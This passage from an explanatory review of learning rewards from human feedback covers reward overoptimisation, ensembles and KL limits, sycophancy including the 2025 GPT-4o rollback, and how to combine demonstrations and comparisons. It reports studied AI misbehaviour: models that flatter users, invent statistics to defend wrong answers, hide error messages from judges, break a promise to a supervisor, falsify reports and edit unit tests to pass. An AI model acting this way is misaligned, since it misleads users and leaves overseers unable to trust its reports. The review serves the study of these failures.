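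The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the researchers fix the pairs in advance. Under the same assumptions, a *pessimistic* method succeeds. It gives each answer the lowest score that it receives under any reward reasonably consistent with the data. The data don't rule out that invented sources are very bad, so both answers containing them get low scores. The value of a heading is well established, so "heading only" scores highest.

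Pessimism also reduces how much the data must cover. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that ordinary methods need *all-policy coverage*, meaning enough examples of whatever any candidate policy might do, whereas a pessimistic method can do nearly as well as any single policy that the data cover well. But it will also pass over excellent behaviour that nobody has compared.

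### Fresh comparisons, ensembles and limits on optimisation

Supporters of learned rewards can reply that a frozen reward model is an artificial target, since developers can keep collecting comparisons. The Atari results support them. Gao and colleagues' formula also predicts a benefit. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the true reward rises by

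βd log k,

provided that α and β stay the same and the distances add up. A second round adds 0.69βd, a third adds 0.41βd and a fourth only 0.29βd. In the simulations of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, which showed a similar levelling-off, training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the agent from its original fine-tuned version in each round was also a robust choice, because agents that carried on from an earlier round often failed to recover from its overoptimization.

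Tien and colleagues provide the main evidence against relying on fresh comparisons to fix a reward model. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten new attempts from the current agent, added accurate comparisons of them to the data, and continued training both the reward model and the agent. The reward model still predicted comparisons very well, and the agent still performed poorly. They call the experiment preliminary, but it suggests that fresh comparisons may fail to correct a reward model that has already learned to rely on the wrong feature.

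An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained on different samples of the same comparisons. Where the comparisons provide little information, the models' errors tend to differ, so averaging their scores lowers those that are wrongly high. In McKinney and colleagues' grid, an ensemble of five removed the failures, and every new agent did at least as well as the original. Eisenstein and colleagues, whom Aouad and colleagues cite, concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking in language models but do not eliminate it. An ensemble offers little protection against an error that all its models share. For example, if the spoon approaches from the front in nearly every recording, five models could all learn to reward moving it backwards.

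The most general remedy is to limit how far the agent can move from its starting point, since this doesn't require finding the error, but it also limits how much the agent can improve. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't produce a higher true reward at any given distance from the starting point, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. A developer still has to decide where to stop, and the proxy reward doesn't show when the true reward has peaked.

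Agents can even learn to exploit the limit itself. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise behaviour unlike that in the comparisons, and subtracted its estimate of the difference from the robot's reward. The robot exploited the classifier as well and performed even worse than before.

Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to find a policy under controlled conditions, then checking the policy itself before using it. That check must use evidence other than the reward model's score, such as the game score in Atari or the robot's success at feeding. When no such measure exists, developers must again rely on the judgment of people, or of models used in their place.

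## When the people or models doing the judging can be misled

A reward model that learned its comparisons perfectly would also learn the judges' mistakes. Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct a mistake that most judges share, and similar judges may also miss it when they do a final check of the trained agent.

### How agreement comes to be rewarded

A language model shows *sycophancy* when it affirms a user's beliefs against the facts or sound judgment. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues, first published in 2023, that among answers of similar truthfulness and quality, people were more likely to prefer the one that matched the user's beliefs.

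OpenAI had this problem in a released product. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said its changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

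*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI asked testers to look at tone and style but didn't mention sycophancy. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off" before its release, but users reacted well to it in trials against the old version, and OpenAI released it. The trials relied on much the same kind of judgment as the faulty reward, so they were unlikely to expose the fault. Because the company's account is not an experiment, it can't show how much of the change came from the thumbs ratings.

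### From biased comparisons to a more biased model

Shapira and colleagues explain mathematically how this can happen, in two stages. Consider a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. In the first stage, judges compare answers and a reward model learns from them. If the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting equals

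average of log[P / (1 − P)],

where P is the probability that judges prefer the agreeing answer in a pair containing one of each. If P is 60% in every such pair, agreement earns 0.41 more on average. But a preference for agreement in most pairs is not enough. If P is 60% in nine pairs and 1% in a tenth, the average is −0.09, and the reward slightly favours correction.

In the second stage, the agent trains on that reward with a KL penalty of strength β. Because the best policy weights each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), agreement becomes more common exactly when

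average of e^(r/β) over agreeing answers > average of e^(r/β) over correcting answers,

with both averages taken over the reference model's own answers. Suppose this model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 1.5 and every correcting answer 1. With β = 1, training raises the rate of agreement to 29%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 97%.

When the penalty is strong, the average scores determine whether training raises or lowers agreement, but a few very high scores can matter more when it is weak. Suppose the correcting answers still score 1, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and the tenth is unusually charming and scores 3. The average agreeing answer scores only 0.3, so training with β = 2 reduces agreement from 20% to 17%. With β = 0.5, agreement rises to 58%. A developer who tried only β = 2 would conclude that the reward discouraged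 sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the top-scoring answer from a larger number of attempts made agreement with the user more common on those questions and rarer on the others.

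Their proposed correction subtracts an amount λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = β log(average of e^(r/β) for agreeing ÷ average of e^(r/β) for correcting),

or zero if that is negative. In the example with scores of 1.5 and 1, λ is 0.5 and the rate of agreement stays at 20%. Of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the reference model, this one is closest to the result of ordinary training. It does nothing about the original 20%, though. It also requires developers to know which beliefs are false and to detect agreement reliably, and an agent could learn to exploit the detector's errors. Shapira and colleagues derived the correction but did not train a model with it. They cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

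The bias in real comparisons varies by dataset. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in three public datasets of human judgments. For each dataset, they took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where the user was right, so these results only weakly support the idea that judges simply like flattery.

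Some margins differed widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, people vote on answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT users do when they click thumbs up or thumbs down. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that having people judge answers to their own prompts makes sycophancy worse, because people who hold a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that repeats it. The datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test the conjecture.

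AI judges can have the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values that they expected to reward agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write grading rubrics for them. The social-harmony rubric favoured avoiding corrections even when the user was factually wrong. A small model trained on rubrics that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% when the rubrics emphasised the opposite values. The effect was modest even though the values were chosen to produce it, and among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

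Sycophancy can also increase without any further training. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models when a short profile of the user came before the question.

### Evaluators who accept more wrong answers

Judges may also approve a wrong answer because they can't tell it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured whether training makes this more likely. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests.

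The question-answering model learned from a reward model trained on either human judgments of similar arguments or general preferences in Chatbot Arena. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so the programming reward simulated a hurried evaluator by checking only the two easiest tests.

| Task and training reward | Rise in evaluators' approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
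|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely increased in any of the three cases. The last two columns count only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed cannot explain the rise. The evaluators were also no less careful with the trained model, since they used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

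The trained model had become better at defending wrong answers. It invented statistics that sounded relevant, whereas the original model's were sometimes nonsensical. It also stopped contradicting itself. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator thought of. In one case, a program passed all of the evaluator's tests but failed 73% of the benchmark's tests.

When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the model improved at the task and misled people much less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause. Having people check a trained agent also gives a developer only limited reassurance, because the tricks that worked on the proxy reward also worked on these evaluators, who took no part in the training. More time or better tools might have helped them, and the experiments used small models by current standards.

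### Judges who see only part of an attempt

Even a careful judge can't penalise a failure they can't see. OpenAI's grasping robot exploited this by accident when it held its hand between the camera and the object. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general problem using an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages, and a judge who reads only the log.

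An invented example shows how the agent learns to hide its failures. Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10 and skipping the job is worth 0. A failure is worth −2 if the error is visible and −4 if it is hidden, because the user then doesn't know to fix it. A blank log means that the agent either skipped the job or hid a failure. If a judge who sees a blank log assigns probability q to a hidden failure, the judge values the log at −4q.

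| What the agent does | True value | Value to a trusting judge (q = 10%) | Value to a suspicious judge (q = 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts the job, shows errors | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Attempts the job, hides errors | 3.0 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Skips the job | 0 | −0.4 | −3.2 |

When the judge is trusting, the agent's best policy is to hide errors, and more comparisons only make it more likely to learn that policy. The agent loses this incentive once q exceeds 50%, because a blank log then looks worse to the judge than an error message.

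Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a successful installation normally produces no message. If the judge assumes that silence means the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to produce long logs that the user doesn't want. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

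Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. Suppose the judge always sees the same thing when the same thing happens, and no truly best policy looks best to the judge. They prove that if training finds a policy that does look best to the judge, that policy must show at least one of the two behaviours relative to a truly best policy. The argument also applies to direct preference optimization.

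A learning algorithm could account for what the judge can't see. In four small simulations where ordinary training failed, an algorithm given the judge's exact beliefs found the best policy three times, once by what Lang and colleagues consider luck. But even perfect knowledge of the judge's beliefs can leave some preferences unknown. In the installation example, a successful log looks the same whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so no comparison can show whether the user minds the suppression when nothing goes wrong. Showing the judge more of the attempt, or finding a reliable way to question the agent about what happened, would address the judge's limited view more directly.

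### Whether people have a stable preference to report

Learning from comparisons also assumes that a judge's choice reflects a reasonably settled opinion. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* by asking fifty people to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of these trials. One participant chose an explanation of how Lucifer came to be associated with Venus, then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

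Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. Participants could no longer see the two answers side by side and may have trusted the page over their memory, so the result doesn't prove that their first choices were arbitrary. Ordinary data collection also doesn't involve swapped answers. But the result suggests that asking judges to explain their choices is a poor way to catch errors, since people can give fluent reasons for a choice they didn't make.

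Wu also calmly told fifteen language models that they had preferred the answer they had actually rejected. Nine almost always objected, and the other six accepted the false claim in 4–33% of trials. Some of the models seem to have been checking their earlier text. When Wu had them first give only their choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Models gave in much more often under open pressure, at a median rate of 91% across thirteen models.

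To see how much unreliable labels matter, Wu reversed some of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 10% of them lowered one model's accuracy on comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points. But reversing just 16% halved the average difference between that model's scores for preferred and rejected answers, as did reversing 33% for a larger model. When 30% of the labels were reversed, choosing the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while choosing the clearest pairs left it largely intact. This is worrying because judges are least certain about close calls. The usual accuracy test barely detects this damage, much as it failed to reveal the feeding robot's faulty reward.

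Judges may also have stable preferences that an algorithm misreads. The standard method assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Another theory is that they judge how good the decisions were and prefer the clip with less *regret*, the total loss from choosing actions worse than the best available.

In the corridor example, suppose each move gives the robot a reward of −1, reaching the door adds 5, and there is no discounting. Two clips start three squares from the door and last two moves. In one the robot steps forward twice, and in the other it steps back and then forward. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard method predicts that a judge will prefer each one half the time. But the step back wastes two moves, which gives the second clip a regret of 2, and a Bradley–Terry judge using regret would prefer the direct clip 88% of the time. An algorithm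 that assumed the judge was comparing total reward could fit that preference only by learning a different reward from the one the person had in mind.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's answers better fit the model of preference that the algorithm assumes. Participants learned the rules of a simple delivery game and compared clips of it. Showing them each clip's total reward or regret shifted their choices towards the corresponding model, as did teaching them to calculate it. Showing these values is impractical because it requires the true reward, which the comparisons are supposed to reveal. Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted choices significantly towards total reward, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did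 not shift them significantly towards regret.

The learned rewards usually improved too, although in one experiment, teaching people to use total reward made the learned rewards worse. Most groups in the practical tests had only nine or ten participants. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference between these theories largely disappears when a language model gives a single answer, so the results matter most for tasks with many steps. Better questions can make people's answers easier to interpret, but they don't help a judge notice a hidden error.

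### Models that learn to please the grader

In all these cases, training rewards the wrong behaviour. Even when training rewards the right behaviour, an agent can learn to produce it by working out what its grader will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this *reward-seeking*. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for it in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

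An honest model and a reward-seeking one behave alike whenever the grader rewards honesty, so the researchers had to tell the two motives apart. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and memos, and trained copies of each version on them. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and another learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, so the copies had no examples of AI behaviour to imitate.

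In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. The researchers also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, later versions increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership. Their responses to conflicts between other parties changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

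The trend was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. It comes from a single training run, tested mostly on short programming problems, and training on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. However, the method gave sensible results on two models already known to cheat. Redwood Research had trained them on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests. One model's tendency to follow the grader's style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the same model without that training. The other's rose only from 2 to 15 points.

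Those two models learned from unit tests, without human comparisons. Højmark and colleagues argue that working out what the grader rewards is a good strategy under almost any reward, so more reinforcement learning gives a model more chances to discover it. The argument applies whether the grader is a final check, a step judge, a rubric or a reward model. A better grader removes errors that the agent could exploit, but even a perfect one can't distinguish an agent that shares the developer's aims from one that predicts the grade, because both earn full marks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, points out that the two agents may behave differently when nobody is grading.

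Højmark and colleagues suggest measuring this tendency throughout training, since a sudden rise might reveal that the grader has started to reward something the developers don't want. They have not yet shown that the measurement works as a warning. It may also become less reliable as models improve, because a more capable model might recognise the belief as planted.

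## The kinds of feedback compared, and combined

Demonstrations, rewards and comparisons leave out different things, so many researchers want agents to learn from several kinds of feedback at once. The Atari agents, for example, learned from both demonstrations and comparisons.

### Feedback as a choice among options

An algorithm that combines signals needs a common way to interpret them. In 2020, Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed *reward-rational choice*, which treats each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and so as evidence about the reward the person had in mind. In a simplified form used by Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, the probability that a person chooses option c is

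P(c) = e^(βR(c)) / sum of e^(βR(c′)) over all options c′,

where R(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0, the person chooses at random.

The kinds of feedback differ in the options a person chooses from. A judge comparing two clips has two options, and with β = 1 the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. A demonstrator chooses from everything the agent could have done. Someone who presses an emergency stop chooses between halting the robot and letting it carry on. Even a designer writing a reward function chooses from all the reward functions they could have written.

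Suppose a robot can reach a door along a corridor, over a rug or through a flower bed, and its owner has one of three goals. The owner drives the robot along the corridor. That makes speed an unlikely goal, because the rug is the quickest route, but it leaves open whether the owner cares more about the flowers or the rug. The owner then watches two recordings and prefers the route over the rug to the one through the flower bed. This counts against protecting the rug but fits the other two goals equally well. If β is 1 and the goals start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

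| Owner's main goal | Reward for corridor, rug, flower bed | Demonstration only | Comparison only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the flowers | 2, 1, 0 | 47% | 42% | 67% |
| Protect the rug | 2, 0, 1 | 47% | 16% | 24% |
| Arrive quickly | 0, 2, 1 | 6% | 42% | 9% |

With a more reliable owner (β = 5), the two judgments together would make protecting the flowers more than 99% likely.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the possible rewards, and combine feedback by keeping only the rewards that fit all of it. If several remain, most existing methods pick one arbitrarily, but they choose the behaviour with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose the owner has given only the comparison, and it is completely reliable, so the goal is either to protect the flowers or to arrive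 quickly. Taking the corridor could lose 2 points relative to the best route, while taking the rug could lose at most 1, so a cautious robot that had to pick one route would take the rug.

This caution works only if the true goal is among those that remain. The probabilities in the table also assume that the owner's errors are independent. If the owner wrongly thinks the rug is washable, their demonstrations, ratings and comparisons will all reflect that belief, and combining them will make the algorithm more confident in the mistake.

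### Six kinds of feedback on the same tasks

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments: six with moving robots, one with a robot arm and three with driving tasks. The feedback consisted of:

- *ratings* of clips from 1 to 10;
- *comparisons* of two clips;
- *demonstrations* by an expert agent;
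- *corrections*, in which the expert agent improved on a given clip;
- *descriptions*, which gave an average reward for a group of similar situations and actions;
- *descriptive preferences*, which compared two such groups.

For each kind of feedback, the researchers trained a reward model on about 10,000 examples, froze it and used it to train an agent. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, but demonstrations worked best for a swimming robot. Other kinds often matched or beat ordinary comparisons. In three environments, some agents performed as well as the expert, but agents for the swimming robot and the four-legged Ant did much worse than those trained with the true reward.

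The descriptions had an advantage that people would struggle to reproduce. Each one gave the average true reward for a small group of similar situations, so 10,000 of them described the true reward in fairly fine detail, while each comparison gave only a choice between two clips. The methods therefore received similar numbers of examples but different amounts of information. The experiment also did not measure human effort, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect in practice.

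Descriptions were also the most robust to errors the researchers added to the feedback for a simulated running robot. Errors in ratings and comparisons moved the learned reward further from the true one. But moderate errors sometimes improved the agent's performance, especially when the feedback took the form of corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the errors kept the reward model from giving too much weight to small differences between clips.

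The study measured the agents' true returns and how closely the learned rewards matched the true ones, but it did not measure exploitation. A closer match did not reliably produce a better agent. The humanoid robot did nearly as well as the expert with a poorly matched reward, while Ant did badly with a well-matched one. Ant may have exploited an error in its reward, or it may have failed to learn. To tell which, one would need to check whether Ant scored higher than a good agent on the learned reward, as the feeding robot did. The medical experiments provide more direct evidence about safety, because fine-tuning on examples and training on a rubric had opposite effects on performance on criteria withheld from training.

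Metz and colleagues also averaged the rewards from all six kinds of feedback. The combined reward matched the best single kind for the running robot, but did no better than the average single kind for a two-legged walker. Adding more signals doesn't always help, even when they all come from the same true reward.

### Ranking successes, ordinary attempts and failures

Developers often use demonstrations first and comparisons later. Timing can matter, as it did for the video-editing agent whose step reward had to be phased out. LEOPARD, a method from Brown and colleagues, instead uses all the feedback throughout training. It ranks successful demonstrations above the agent's attempts, and those attempts above failed demonstrations. A person can also rank the demonstrations within each group.

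Reward-rational choice has trouble with this kind of data. It treats a demonstration as a choice from all possible behaviours, which are usually too many to add up, and it has no natural way to represent a failed demonstration. LEOPARD considers only recorded attempts. For each attempt i, it calculates the probability of choosing that attempt over everything ranked below it:

P(i) = e^(βRᵢ) / (e^(βRᵢ) + sum of e^(βRₖ) over attempts k ranked below i)

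Suppose β is 1 and the reward model scores a success 4, an ordinary attempt 2 and a failure 0. The probability of choosing the success over the other two is then 0.87, and the probability of choosing the ordinary attempt over the failure is 0.88. Training raises the product of these probabilities, here 0.76. A product above one half guarantees that the reward model ranks every pair in the data correctly, but the guarantee doesn't extend to behaviour outside the data.

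The ranking also becomes false if the agent comes to outperform its demonstrator, because the agent's attempts would still be ranked below the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues had to change the ranking for the opposite reason in a task called Cliff Walking, where the agent's own attempts could easily be as bad as the failed demonstrations.

The LEOPARD experiments covered four simulated tasks, with 16 training runs per setting. Given comparisons and successful demonstrations, LEOPARD beat two existing methods on every task. On Half Cheetah, for example, it scored 5,650, while the best version of the method that applies inverse reinforcement learning first and then learns from comparisons scored 1,540. Part of the advantage may come from the rankings of the demonstrations, which the other methods couldn't use.

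Brown and colleagues also varied the kinds of feedback while keeping the total amount roughly constant, so an agent trained on two kinds received about half as much of each.

| Feedback given to LEOPARD | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Successful demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and successes | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
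| Successes and failures | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

No combination clearly beat successful demonstrations alone, given the variation between runs. But comparisons and successful demonstrations together did fairly well on most tasks, while comparisons alone failed badly at Cliff Walking. A developer who doesn't know which signal will suit a task may therefore want to use both. Failed demonstrations seemed to help in Cliff Walking but hurt performance in Half Cheetah and Ant, perhaps partly because they took up budget that could have gone to successful ones.

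The Cliff Walking averages exclude runs in which the agent kept walking off the cliff. This happened in three of the 16 runs with successful demonstrations alone, in two of the 16 for each mixture that included comparisons, and in none with comparisons alone or with successful and failed demonstrations together. These runs matter most for safety, but there are too few to show which feedback prevents such failures.

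### Repairing a hand-written reward

A designer's reward may be mostly right and contain one serious mistake. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use comparisons to correct the mistake and keep the rest. Their method, *Preference-Based Reward Repair*, repeats four steps:

1. Train an agent on the current reward.
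2. Record attempts by this agent and by a separate reference policy, such as one that imitates a few demonstrations.
3. Ask a judge to compare the agent's attempts with the reference policy's.
4. Learn a correction, g, and add it to the original reward.

The correction minimises

preference loss + λ₁ × average of [g(first)² + g(second)²] over pairs the original reward ranks correctly + λ₂ × average of g(preferred)² over pairs it ranks wrongly,

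where g(first), g(second) and g(preferred) are the total corrections to those attempts. The λ₁ term discourages changes where the original reward agrees with the judge. Where they disagree, the λ₂ term discourages raising the preferred attempt's score, so the method tends to lower the other one. Both weights shrink as training continues, which allows other corrections if the evidence requires them.

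One test used a small garden with nine tomatoes. The true reward counted each watered tomato once. The hand-written reward also gave the agent credit for standing at a sprinkler that made the tomatoes look watered, so the agent went there and stayed. The reference policy watered three tomatoes, and the judge preferred its attempts. An algorithm could fit this preference by raising the value of those three tomatoes or by lowering the value of the sprinkler. The ordinary preference loss led it to overvalue the three tomatoes, and the agent copied the reference policy without exploring the rest of the garden. Lowering the sprinkler's value instead preserves the agent's incentive to find all nine.

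The other tasks also had rewards that agents were known to exploit.

| Task | Fault in the hand-written reward | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes | Pays for standing at the sprinkler | 361 |
| Merging traffic | Rewards average speed, so cars block the on-ramp | 361 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts low costs ahead of health | 1,521 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | Ignores the political cost of restrictions | 6,241 |

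After two rounds, repaired rewards produced much better agents than rewards learned from comparisons alone in every task except traffic, where the two methods performed about equally well. Once reward repair had begun collecting comparisons, no alternative significantly outperformed it in any task. But two rounds of the pandemic task took 12,482 comparisons, each between two complete simulated pandemics, which would be a lot of work for people.

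The tomato task also gives direct evidence that comparisons alone are not necessarily safer than a hand-written reward. After 1,800 comparisons, a reward model trained from scratch had learned to reward the agent each time it entered a square with a tomato, because attempts that visited more of these squares had always been preferred. The agent then stayed on one tomato. The hand-written reward had the sprinkler fault, but it counted each tomato only once.

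Repairing a reward does not remove every exploitable error. When agents trained on the repaired insulin reward for much longer than before, their performance eventually deteriorated. In the tomato task, performance also fell with a noisier judge, which was right only 75% of the time on pairs it had previously judged correctly 90% of the time. The method failed in the tomato task when it started from a random reward, because that reward contained nothing useful to repair.

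Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions including error-free judgments, the agent does at least as well as the reference policy once its behaviour stops changing between rounds. The reward is then unhackable with respect to those two policies, but not necessarily any others. In practice, a randomly initialised reference policy worked almost as well as the usual one, although the guarantee is then weak because it only ensures that the agent does at least as well as random behaviour.

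### Choosing what to ask, and where

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses which kind of feedback a developer should request when several are available and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In its example with only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations ruled out the most candidate rewards. Each demonstration shows, for every state it passes through, that the demonstrator's action is at least as good as any alternative.

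With unlimited feedback, comparisons rule out more reward functions than demonstrations do, because they can rank any two attempts, including two bad ones. The owner in the earlier example could drive along the corridor a thousand times without revealing whether the flowers or the rug mattered more. Comparing the other two routes once would help, and so would closing the corridor and asking for another demonstration.

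Learning the reward can require feedback from more than one environment. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward uncertain in ways that matter in others. For example, if the owner's house has no stairs, feedback about routes through it can't show how much the owner minds the robot using stairs.

Their algorithm first chooses environments that reveal different things about the reward, then chooses informative feedback within them. They tested it on two sets of 50 grid layouts, with ten in each set held out. Agents trained on the resulting rewards made no serious mistakes in the held-out layouts of one set and almost none in the other. The same amount of feedback chosen at random gave worse results.

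The best kind of feedback also depended on how the researchers selected it. In layouts containing lava, randomly chosen emergency stops were more informative than randomly chosen comparisons. The stops tended to occur just before the agent entered lava, while the two attempts in a comparison rarely differed in whether they touched it.

The algorithm uses a simulated teacher that has access to the true reward and can calculate which feedback would reveal it. Real developers lack this advantage, but they can still follow the general advice to collect feedback in varied settings, especially ones that force a choice between things the person cares about.

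### What simulated feedback leaves untested

All four sets of experiments generated feedback from a known true reward. This let the researchers measure success exactly, but it also meant that the different kinds of feedback could disagree only because of random errors or an imperfect expert. A real person might drive fast when demonstrating a route but prefer cautious driving when comparing recordings. An algorithm would then need a rule for which signal to follow, and these experiments provide little guidance on what that rule should be.

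Simulated feedback also leaves out most of the differences in human effort. Simulated ratings use the same scale throughout, but the ratings Ziegler and colleagues collected from people did not, and few people could assign a number to a group of robot joint positions. A fair comparison would give each kind of feedback the same amount of human time.

Simulating people realistically requires assumptions about how they judge. For Cliff Walking, Brown and colleagues generated comparisons from a modified reward that gave credit for getting closer to the goal, because they thought people would notice such progress. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared complete attempts instead of short clips because people do not judge short clips by their total reward.

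The most important limitation for safety is that these simulated judges know the true reward and so cannot be deceived. An agent gains nothing by hiding an error or arguing persuasively for a wrong answer. A more direct test would have the same people demonstrate a task with a fault they could easily miss, and score and compare attempts at it. It would then measure how often agents trained on each kind of feedback, alone or in combination, exploited the fault.
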